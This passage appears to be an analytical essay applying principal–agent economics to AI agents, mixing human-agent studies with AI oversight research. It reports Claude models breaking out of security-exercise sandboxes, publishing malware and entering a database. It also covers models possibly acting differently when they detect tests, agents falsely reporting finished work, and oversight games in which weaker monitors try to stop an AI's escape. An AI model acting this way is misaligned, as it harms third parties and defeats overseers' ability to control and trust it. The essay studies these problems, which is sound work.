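*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) measures how much people lose to a better-informed human agent by comparing the homes that American estate agents sold for clients with the homes they sold for themselves. Estate agents have an incentive to persuade clients to sell too quickly and too cheaply. For example, if waiting would add $11,100 to the price of a $300,000 house, an estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the price would earn only about $167 for the additional work, while the client would gain nearly all of the increase.

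Levitt and Syverson found that estate agents selling their own homes waited 9.5 days longer and got 3.7% more than when they sold clients' homes, after allowing for observable differences between the houses. On a $300,000 home, 3.7% is $11,100. Clients had the right to refuse any offer, so the agents' influence must have come largely from their advice. Some of the gap might instead reflect unrecorded differences, such as how well the homes were maintained. However, Levitt and Syverson also found larger distortions where agents had a greater information advantage, which is harder to explain by better maintenance.

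A field experiment with taxi drivers in Athens gives stronger evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled how much the agent, here the driver, thought each passenger knew about the city and its fares (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013, *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*). Five undercover experimenters, working in groups of three, took 348 rides on 16 routes. In each group, one passenger asked in Greek for the destination. Another also spoke Greek but said he did not know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he did not know how Greek taxi fares worked either.

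According to an earlier version of the paper (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), drivers kept all the extra money they made, whether they owned or leased the car, so they had good reason to take advantage of passengers. A minute on a detour earned a driver about €0.37 after fuel, compared with €0.16 for a minute in a traffic jam. The experimenters carried hidden satellite trackers, so the researchers could compare each route and fare with the correct one.

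Drivers hardly ever took the apparent locals on detours, and their detours with both kinds of stranger were about twice as long on average. They overcharged about one in five of the English-speaking passengers and about one in twenty of the others. Greek strangers therefore paid for unnecessary kilometres, but usually at the correct rate. Most drivers did not cheat at all, and those who did cheated mainly when they thought the passenger could not check.

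In the published study, Balafoutas and colleagues found no effect of passengers' apparent wealth on cheating. The 2011 version, which covered half as many rides, had suggested that drivers cheated richer passengers more.

The drivers and routes were much the same for all three passengers, so the experiment isolates the effect of the passenger's ignorance. It does not show whether a more skilled driver would have cheated more. Such a driver would know more short cuts and more detours that a stranger would find plausible. Balafoutas and colleagues mention a Swiss study with a similar pattern, in which an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That study also compared patients who knew different amounts, rather than surgeons of different ability.

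These studies support Hanson on one point: hidden information is on his list of things that make agency harder, and the losses it caused were far from catastrophic. The studies are less reassuring about more capable AI, because if an owner understands a smaller fraction of what each new agent does, she becomes more like the passenger who speaks English.

### Successive Claude models

Developers can test AI agents of different ability on the same task, which is difficult to do with human agents. Phelps and Ranson (2023) summarised an early test in a comment on Hanson's article. Shopping agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principals' objectives. When the researchers changed who knew what, the older GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its existing preferences. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now far behind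 the best models.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model, still trying to complete the exercise, used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

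Anthropic then built a simulated version of this situation and tested other models in it. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still often enough to concern the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was at least as good as Mythos 5 at cybersecurity.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, continued the pattern. The AI evaluator METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 (Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards) on tasks whose results people can verify. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. Yet Pogorelec and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,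 Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, both report that in Anthropic's controlled tests it was less inclined to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

Capability therefore rose across these models while the tendency to exceed permissions fell. This is evidence against the idea that more capable agents must be more biased, but it doesn't show that capability itself reduces bias. The newer models may behave better because Anthropic worked on the problem. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced one fault behind the incidents, the habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Mythos 5 also seems to have been unusually bad, so almost any successor would have looked like an improvement.

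Bias in these models is also harder to summarise than a preference for extra boxes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 in many tests of ability, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of tests. A model that exceeds its permissions half as often as another will still cause more harm if each occasion does three times the damage.

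The comparison is even less reliable if a model suspects it is being tested. It may behave well to pass the test, or badly because it thinks nobody can be hurt. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with real systems. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation, and it was wrong. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

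A model that doesn't mention being tested may still know that it is. Bergemann and colleagues note that Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked, although it rarely says so during realistic tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. If newer models are better at recognising tests, the rates alone cannot show whether they exceed their permissions less often because they are less biased, because they know someone is watching, or both.

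When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain how its models would behave. In Bergemann and colleagues' terms, the average bias may have fallen while uncertainty about it rose, and both the bias and the uncertainty cause losses for the principal.

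## Whether monitoring can keep pace, and what it costs

An owner who cannot rely on tests can still watch the agent while it works. In the example of the freelance buyer, catching carelessness half the time cut his rent from $30 to $6, but that assumed the owner would recognise carelessness when she saw it. Even with a perfect record of an AI agent's work, she may be unsure whether the agent did it well.

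### Seeing, judging and acting in time

Monitoring requires the principal to spend resources on three separate tasks: seeing what the agent did, judging whether that was right, and acting before it is too late.

Suppose the bakery's agent writes to 300 firms in twenty minutes and orders from Crane. It saves every message for a few cents, so the owner can see what it did almost for free. But to judge the choice, she has to find out whether Bell's quote was for equally thick cardboard, which takes an hour on the phone, and an hour of her time is worth $40. Crane starts cutting the cardboard half an hour after receiving an order, and then charges $500 to cancel. By the time she learns that Bell would have been $300 better, switching would leave her $200 worse off.

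She could make the agent wait for her approval, but then each order would take as long as she takes to approve it. A more detailed log would give her more to read without giving her more time.

How late she finds out depends on how someone set up the agent. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent does before involving the user again. The same model can therefore fail differently on the same task. If it pauses after drawing up a shortlist, the owner can ask about Bell, but if it reports only after paying, she can only ask about the cancellation fee. All twelve kinds of failure the researchers identified occurred at both low and high autonomy, so frequent pauses do not rule any of them out.

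AI companies face the same problem on a larger scale. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which does not delay the model's work, from interventions that block an action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and on a larger scale than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the system and stop forming their own understanding of the task. This can go on for a long time before they miss a failure, so a period without accidents is poor evidence that they are still checking properly.

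### A complete record that nobody understands

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines an AI system's monitorability as how well we can tell what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A log helps much more with the first of these than with the second.

An AI agent's log may contain its plans, its messages, the tools it used and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that all this is long, dense and spread across components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may be impossible to answer in practice. The written reasoning also doesn't always reflect what drove the agent's actions. If the agent writes in its log that Crane offers the best overall value, the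 owner still doesn't know whether the commission affected the ranking.

Aradhyamath (2026) argues in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap* that this problem is deeper than economists usually consider. Principal–agent theory treats unequal information as a gap that contracts can narrow, but in a neural network the gap is a property of the model itself. Even if a contract gave the owner a record of every calculation that led to Crane, she would be no closer to an explanation.

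Human buyers are opaque too, and their employers cannot record their thoughts. But employers know a great deal about what people tend to want, which helps them guess why a buyer favours a supplier who takes him to lunch. An AI agent has a different advantage, because its owner can run it again on the same 300 quotes without the commission and see whether it still chooses Crane. She would learn something about its reasons without understanding the model, but she would first have to suspect the commission.

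A record is also useless until someone looks at the right part of it. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during security exercises, and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company found them in August, and they included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

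### Roads and trucks

*Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of Indonesian road building by the economist Benjamin Olken, provides good evidence that monitoring changes what people do. Olken studied more than 600 villages that were building roads with public money. Central government auditors normally examined about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for a random selection of villages to learn in advance that auditors would certainly come. To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the materials and labour should have cost. Olken then compared these estimates with what the villages said they had spent.

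Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, or nearly a third, and Olken estimated that the audits were worth more than they cost. But a good deal of money still went missing. The auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which seldom led to punishment. Audited villages also gave more jobs to relatives of the officials in charge, which suggests that some officials replaced one benefit with another.

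Olken also tried encouraging villagers to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and had little effect overall. Olken argued that villagers had a personal stake in their wages, whereas everyone shared the loss from a thin road and could leave the complaining to others. Knowledge may have mattered too, since a villager knows whether he got paid but not how much gravel is under the road.

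Cheaper monitoring can also change who owns assets. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, George Baker and Thomas Hubbard's 2004 study of American trucking, starts from the fact that a driver can arrive at the same time by keeping a steady speed or by driving fast and taking a long break. Driving fast uses more fuel and wears out the truck. A haulage company that owns the truck pays for this but can't see how the driver drives. A driver who owns the truck pays for it himself and so takes more care, but he also has more reason to spend time looking for other loads to use in bargaining with the company.

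On-board computers let companies see how drivers treated their trucks. Using government surveys from 1987 and 1992, Baker and Hubbard found that drivers became less likely to own their trucks as the computers spread, especially on hauls where drivers had the most to gain from driving badly. They also found signs that driving improved. Because they compared changes over time among similar groups of trucks, permanent differences between long and short hauls cannot explain the result. Other changes in the industry might have contributed.

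In Grossman and Hart's terms, contracts had not specified how drivers should care for the truck, and making the driver its owner was one way to deal with that gap. Once a company could write a rule about speed and check that drivers followed it, it could own the truck itself, so the fall in monitoring costs moved control rights to the principal.

Control rights could move the other way if monitoring costs rise. If the bakery owner can no longer tell how well her agent searches, she might do better to let the company behind the agent buy the boxes and resell them to her at a fixed price. The company would then bear the cost of a poor search, as an owner-driver bears the cost of a worn engine. It would also own the relationship with the supplier, so the owner would be giving up control in exchange for that protection.

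Better logs may not prevent this, because an owner who sees an order from Crane in an agent's log has no standard to judge it by. A manager who sees in a truck's log that a driver did 75 miles an hour can judge that almost immediately by comparing it with a limit of 60.

### Checking as the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that verification will limit what people gain from AI. Their model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly reduce the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall.

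Suppose a human buyer charges $60 to place an order and checking it costs another $40. If an AI agent places the order for $1 and checking still costs $40, the price of a checked order falls from $100 to $41, and the price of an unchecked one from $60 to $1. If the owner has ten hours a week for checking and each order takes an hour to check, she can check half the orders when the agent places twenty a week, but only 0.5% when it places two thousand.

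Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to these two costs. The examples from the bakery are invented.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: comparing prices for identical boxes | Runaway Risk Zone: choosing a supplier for the next five years |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: icing a wedding cake | Pure Tacit Zone: keeping the goodwill of a difficult landlord |

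They are most worried about the Runaway Risk Zone, because people there may have good private reasons not to check. Suppose each unchecked order has a 1% chance of causing $6,000 of harm, perhaps by exposing customers' details, and the owner would bear $1,000 of it. The expected harm is $60, but her share is only $10. If a $40 check would prevent the harm, skipping it saves her $30 on average but leaves other people with $50 of expected harm.

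METR's *June 2026 progress report* supports one part of this argument. It found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks in areas where progress is easy to verify. But the effort required for checking depends on more than human biology. The owner could ask for a sample box, put a cake in it and carry it round the shop, which would take five minutes. Many other purchases have a similarly quick test.

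She cannot learn from the sample whether Bell's box would have been better. A principal can often verify easily that a choice is acceptable, but verifying that it was the best available may mean repeating the whole search. Easy checks therefore protect her better from disasters than from agency loss.

The person delegating also doesn't need to check everything. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) find that rare random audits can deter every type of AI agent in their model if the evidence of a violation survives, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be made large enough.

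### Why the usual remedies fit badly

In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article, Kolt (2026) doubts that any of the three standard ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents.

Designing an AI agent to care about its own money could perhaps make it respond to incentives and penalties, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt adds that an agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. A business that depends on an agent may also find it expensive to stop using it.

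Kolt's more unusual argument is that incentives often address the wrong problem. A human agent who does harm is often disloyal, whereas an AI agent may be unable to do a task that differs from those in its training. If an AI customer service agent gives wrong information about an unfamiliar policy, threatening it won't make it more accurate.

Kolt expects monitoring to be costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and especially difficult when their tasks, such as running an online shop, have no clear standard of success. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform people.

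If AI agents do fail mostly through incompetence, audits help by finding faults to repair rather than by deterring misconduct, as they did in Indonesia. Village officials there who expected auditors stole less, so the audits worked even before anyone inspected the roads. An agent that misreads delivery dates will keep misreading them until someone finds and fixes the fault. Unlike retraining one careless buyer, that fix can correct every copy of the agent.

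As Kolt observes, monitoring identifies problems without preventing or penalising them. The bakery owner cannot change the model, so if she finds a fault, she depends on the provider or developer to fix it.

### Having AI do the checking

AI can also reduce the work needed for checking. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

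Kolt calls this kind of monitoring "promising—though potentially perilous", because the monitors can have the same faults as the agents they watch. Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence, because two AI systems may have the same blind spots. Claude found four known incidents, which shows that it could recognise such cases, but not how often it would miss a kind of incident that nobody had thought of.

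Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tried to prevent or detect misbehaviour by the other, the Houdini. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

**1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))**,

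where *H* and *G* are the two sides' ratings at that game. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance.

They measured general ability using ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots' answers. A model may be too weak to play a game at all, or so strong that further improvement makes no difference. They assumed that between these extremes, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability, and they estimated how steep the line was for each side.

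They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system being overseen were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player secretly working against them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
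| Backdoor Code | A reviewer detects a flaw planted in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI system from escaping | Monitors improve, the AI system does not | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. In Wargames, monitors improved with ability but still had the lowest estimated success, since faster improvement helps little when a side starts far enough behind.

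These estimates already account for nested oversight, a method meant to help the overseer. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose ability counts equally for both sides and the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the Guard has a 50% chance. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps, each with a 76% chance of success, for 58% overall. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 56%.

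If neither side has an advantage in the game, replacing a single oversight step with a chain of two shorter ones lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Each shorter step succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed. Nested oversight therefore works best on tasks where the overseer already has an advantage.

Engels and colleagues also considered what happens when people have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each generation brings a 10% chance of losing control permanently, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven generations.

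The researchers acknowledge that the games are limited evidence. They told the models to misbehave, and a model that learned to misbehave in training may act differently. The planted flaws were often obvious to people, and role-playing an AI system's escape is very different from escaping. Debate might fail if the debaters colluded to mislead the judge. The success rates for chains of oversight were calculated from separate games, but in a real chain, failure at one step could make failure at the next more likely. The models are also old now, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

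A real overseer may have advantages that these games lack, such as repeated chances to catch the agent. Suppose a monitor has only a 10% chance of noticing each improper order. If those chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of noticing at least one of twenty. But if it misses the first because it has the same blind spot as the agent, it will probably miss the other nineteen too. Using several different monitors may therefore be safer than using the same one more often.

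The owner also has to choose the monitor. If the company that earns Crane's commission supplies it, that company has little reason to make it flag commissions. She could test the monitor by including a few orders she already knows are bad. This is much easier than judging every order herself, but it covers only mistakes she knows how to recognise.

AI monitors may also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

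### What users notice

Users' accounts suggest that serious failures may be the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 posts describing an agent that departed from what its user expected, such as by going beyond the request or falsely reporting that it had done something. They left out cases where the agent could not do the task and sorted the rest into 23 categories.

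They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures. The failures users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than those who merely found it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for, but the same pattern would appear if some users had a failure without noticing it and so reported never having experienced it.

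The posts also leave out failures that users didn't notice. They come mainly from communities interested in programming, and the researchers used them to identify which failures occur, not to measure how often. In the survey, one of the failures users experienced most was an agent that kept running without making progress. The fewest users reported exposure of sensitive information, which may be rare or may be hard to detect.

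Users may not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people, who could describe times when they had overseen an AI system less closely but often hadn't noticed at the time.

### Keeping someone who can judge

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight gets worse because people are overseeing work they no longer do themselves. They draw on an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. For example, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents may assume that an agent will follow its stated plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers use people's feedback to train AI models, so poor oversight may affect later models.

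Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, so it doesn't establish how quickly someone who supervises AI agents loses the ability to judge them. But the mechanism is plausible for the bakery, because an owner who hasn't bought boxes for three years won't know what a reasonable quote is.

Catalini and colleagues also worry that some people will never acquire the skill. Experts learn by doing routine work, so if AI does that work, fewer experts will be able to check the AI's work later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI companies. Researchers who hand over more of their work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors, and companies may employ fewer people who could look for them.

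Companies can pay to prevent this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes systems that track what junior staff can do and assign them tasks slightly beyond it, reducing AI help as they improve. The bakery owner could place every tenth order herself. If each one takes her three hours at $40 an hour, this adds an average of $12 per order. The expense is easy to cut because stopping causes no immediate problem.

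### Checking the company that does the checking

Most people who depend on an AI company's monitoring cannot inspect it, so they rely on outside reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assesses the company's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

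They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to judge the company's monitoring largely from the company's own description, much as the bakery owner judges her agent's search from the paragraph it sends her. Anthropic also had the right to redact their review or prevent its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publishing. They expect different terms in future.

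Their main reason for thinking the risk is low will not hold if the models keep improving. A more capable model could do more harm if it were misaligned, so Anthropic's monitoring and training would have to improve just to keep the risk at its current level.

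## Whether a like-minded agent makes monitoring unnecessary

When checking an agent is expensive, the principal can instead find one that shares their goals. The bakery owner could then skip reading the agent's log.

Political scientists call this idea the ally principle. They have studied it in governments, where legislators pass many decisions to agencies that know more than they do. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, states it as a rule that the principal picks the agent whose views are closest to hers. In another version, the principal should give an agent more discretion the closer its aims are to hers.

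The limit on the bakery's orders follows this rule, rising as the agent's bias shrinks. It was 8,000 boxes for an agent that wants 2,000 too many, and would be 9,500 for one that wants 500 too many. An agent with no bias needs no limit. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), the economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1980 that the rule holds under general conditions, provided that the principal allows every choice within a single range.

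Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, explain that a legislature may choose badly if it decides for itself, because it knows too little, but if it delegates, the decision may reflect the agency's views instead of its own. As their views converge, delegating becomes less risky, but the legislature's lack of knowledge remains as much of a problem as before.

### Allies in government

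Researchers can seldom measure what an agency wants, so many compare periods when one party controls both Congress and the presidency with periods of divided government. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) tested the principle this way in *Delegation and Congressional-Executive Relations*. Jo reports that they found Congress delegated less under divided government, and that members were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party. Bolton and Thrower measured discretion by the money Congress gave each agency between 1980 and 2013, adjusted for the number of pages of spending instructions. They also found that Congress gave agencies more discretion when it was ideologically closer to the president. But Jo also cites a study of state welfare programmes that found no link between delegation and divided government.

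Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, found the opposite of what the principle predicts. In survey responses from 6,000 heads of American state agencies over four decades, officials reported less discretion when they served politicians of their own party, perhaps because they felt more pressure to advance those politicians' goals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of Congress, which used laws and budgets to measure how much discretion legislators permit. The survey measured how much discretion officials believe they have, and a loyal official may have wide powers but feel unable to use them.

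The principle can also fail when the agent is an organisation. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes a choice that a boss can change, but only at a cost. Suppose the bakery's agent leaves the ordering to another AI agent, which wants to order 2,000 more boxes than the owner needs. The main agent corrects an order only if it differs from its own preferred number by more than 1,000 boxes. If the main agent shares the owner's aims, its subordinate can order 1,000 boxes too many without being corrected. If the main agent wants 1,000 boxes too few, the subordinate has to order exactly what the owner needs to avoid correction. The owner does better with the main agent that is less like her, because its bias offsets its subordinate's.

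If the agent can refuse an offer, the principle may even reverse. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) models a proposer who offers a set of options to another side, which can reject them all and keep things as they are. The proposer wants the same result whatever the facts, and offers a wide choice only to avoid a refusal. The more the two sides agree, the less choice the proposer has to offer. The bakery owner, by contrast, gives her agent freedom in order to use its knowledge.

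### Making an ally by training

Legislators have to choose among the officials available, but an AI developer can try to train a like-minded agent. If training reduced the agent's bias from 2,000 boxes to zero, the owner could remove the limit and keep the whole $1,000, but this would not by itself give her control of the agent.

However, Bergemann and colleagues describe a model's aims as emerging from training rather than being simply chosen by the developer, who first rewards the model for predicting text and then modifies those rewards in complicated ways. The resulting aims are often opaque. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out that the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Dessein assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, an assumption they consider unrealistic for AI systems. An owner who doesn't know whether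 her agent wants 500 boxes too many or 3,000 cannot use the ally principle to decide whether to set the limit at 9,500 or 7,000.

She also did not train the agent; its developer did. If a developer succeeds completely in shaping an agent's aims, the agent will serve the developer's interests, and perhaps the bakery's too.

### How much alignment is enough

Herrmann and colleagues ask when an agent is aligned enough to be worth using. Their answer depends on the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and its reach (which decisions and options it has access to).

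One of their examples, adapted here to the bakery, shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. A bankrupt shop offers the owner a sealed pallet of packaging. After paying for it, she is equally likely to lose $500, gain $300 or gain $800. If she decides alone, she buys it and gains $200 on average. Her agent knows a little more, because it can always rule out one of the two wrong values. If it shares her aims, it refuses the pallet when it has ruled out the $800 gain, since the other two outcomes average a $100 loss, and buys it otherwise. She then gains $233 on average.

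Now suppose the agent is equally likely to value any purchase at $400 more than she does or at $300 less, and she doesn't know which. If it values purchases more, it always buys, and she gains $200, the same as without it. If it values them less, it buys only when it has ruled out the loss, and she gains $183. Her average with this agent is about $192, so she should decide for herself.

But if the agent's values differed from hers by less than $100 in either direction, it would make the same choices as an agent that shared her aims, and she would gain the full $233. Misalignment harms her only when it changes a decision, so how much she can tolerate depends on which decisions she delegates.

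A principal who delegates every possible decision can tolerate almost no disagreement with the agent. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she should delegate this widely only if the agent's preferences between options match those she would have if she knew everything it believed and wanted. Suppose that, even with this knowledge, she would prefer one option and the agent another. They can then construct a decision in which the two options have identical results whenever the agent has different beliefs or aims, so that only this disagreement matters. The agent makes the wrong choice for her in that decision, and its knowledge of other matters cannot make up for it, so she would do better to make that decision herself.

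The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and aims, and that any two options can be combined to make a new one. A bakery faces a much narrower range of decisions, so the disagreement might never matter there. Even if the agent shares all her aims, a principal should delegate everything to it only if she has what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust in it. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least a certain amount, she expects the same.

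A limited class of decisions requires much less, as a bet on rain shows. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow, and the agent's owner thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent shares her aims and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks it is badly underconfident and believes that rain is certain if the agent says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. She doesn't yet know what the ticket will cost.

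If the ticket costs $50, the agent buys only when it is going to rain, and she gains $25 on average, compared with nothing if she decided alone. At $90, the agent never buys, and she wouldn't either on her own. At $30, both would always buy. Delegating is therefore at least as good as deciding alone at every price, even though she disagrees with the agent. If she heard it say 60%, she would willingly pay $90 for a ticket that it would refuse to buy.

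She could do even better by asking the agent for its forecast and making the decision herself. This agent has no reason to mislead her, unlike the one that wanted 2,000 more boxes than she needed.

The options available to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. Suppose the owner can buy only from Ashworth, a purchase worth $400 to her, while an agent can buy only from firms where a purchase is worth at least $700 to her. She gains by using the agent even if it always picks the worst of those firms. But an agent's options can also leave her worse off, as with the five-year commitment she never thought to forbid.

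Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error whether to delegate a class of decisions. This method generally led to the right policy in their simulations, but they warn that it is less suitable when the stakes are high. The principal must also see how each decision turned out, so she would have to monitor the agent to learn whether she could stop monitoring it.

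### Why certainty and alignment need each other

An owner may not know that an agent shares their goals. Bergemann and colleagues study how much an owner gains from reducing an agent's average bias and from being more certain what that bias is. They use the same model as for the bakery's orders and let the owner choose the best limit in each case.

| Agent's bias, in boxes | Best limit | Loss with that limit | Loss with no limit |
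|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 3,000, equally likely | 7,764 | $399 | $600 |
| Certainly 2,000 | 8,000 | $352 | $480 |
| 0 or 2,000, equally likely | 8,586 | $185 | $240 |
| Certainly 1,000 | 9,000 | $104 | $120 |

Certainty and a lower average bias each make the other more valuable to the owner. With the best limit, certainty saves her $47 when the average bias is 2,000 boxes and $81 when it is 1,000. Reducing the average bias from 2,000 to 1,000 saves her about $210 when she is uncertain and about $250 when she is certain.

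This happens because she gives a better-aligned agent a looser limit, so knowing its bias precisely protects more decisions. Without a limit, certainty about the bias would save her $120 in either case.

When the average bias is more than about a third of the range, the principal can do better not knowing the agent's exact bias. With the best limit, an agent known to want 4,000 boxes too many costs her $896, while one that is equally likely to want 3,000 or 5,000 too many costs her about $871. This is because the limit restrains the agent if it is the more biased kind, and she still benefits if it turns out to be less biased.

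The formal model still suggests fairly clearly that developers gain more from research into an AI agent's aims when training has already improved those aims on average, as long as someone then adjusts what the agent may do.

### Friend or foe

An agent that might want to do harm is a more serious problem than one with a bias of a few thousand boxes. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI that either fully shares or fully opposes its principal's aims. The principal cannot tell which, but can choose how much information to give the AI.

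In one example, a risky treatment will help 40 of every 100 patients. Treating a patient it helps gains 1 point, treating anyone else loses 1 point, and not treating a patient scores 0. Without the AI, a doctor should treat nobody, because treating everyone would lose 20 points per 100 patients.

The doctor then gives the AI another fact about the patients, which divides them into groups of 40 and 60. Only the AI knows how this fact relates to the treatment. Suppose the 40 are exactly the patients who need it. A friendly AI reports this, so the doctor treats them and gains 40 points. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment, but that two thirds of the group of 60 do. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report agrees with everything the doctor knows. The doctor treats all 60, none of whom need it, and loses 60 points.

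The doctor can limit this harm by giving the AI a fact that singles out fewer patients. Suppose the fact separates just under 20 of the 100 patients from the rest. The AI can no longer persuade the doctor to treat the larger group, because at most 40 of its more than 80 patients could need treatment. It can only get the smaller group treated, so the doctor gains or loses at most about 20 points. If the fact singled out only 10 patients, the limit would be 10 points.

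| | Friendly AI | Hostile AI | Average if 20% likely to be hostile | Average if 40% likely to be hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact divides patients 40/60 | +40 | −60 | +20 | 0 |
| Fact singles out just under 20 | +20 | −20 | +12 | +4 |
| No new information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

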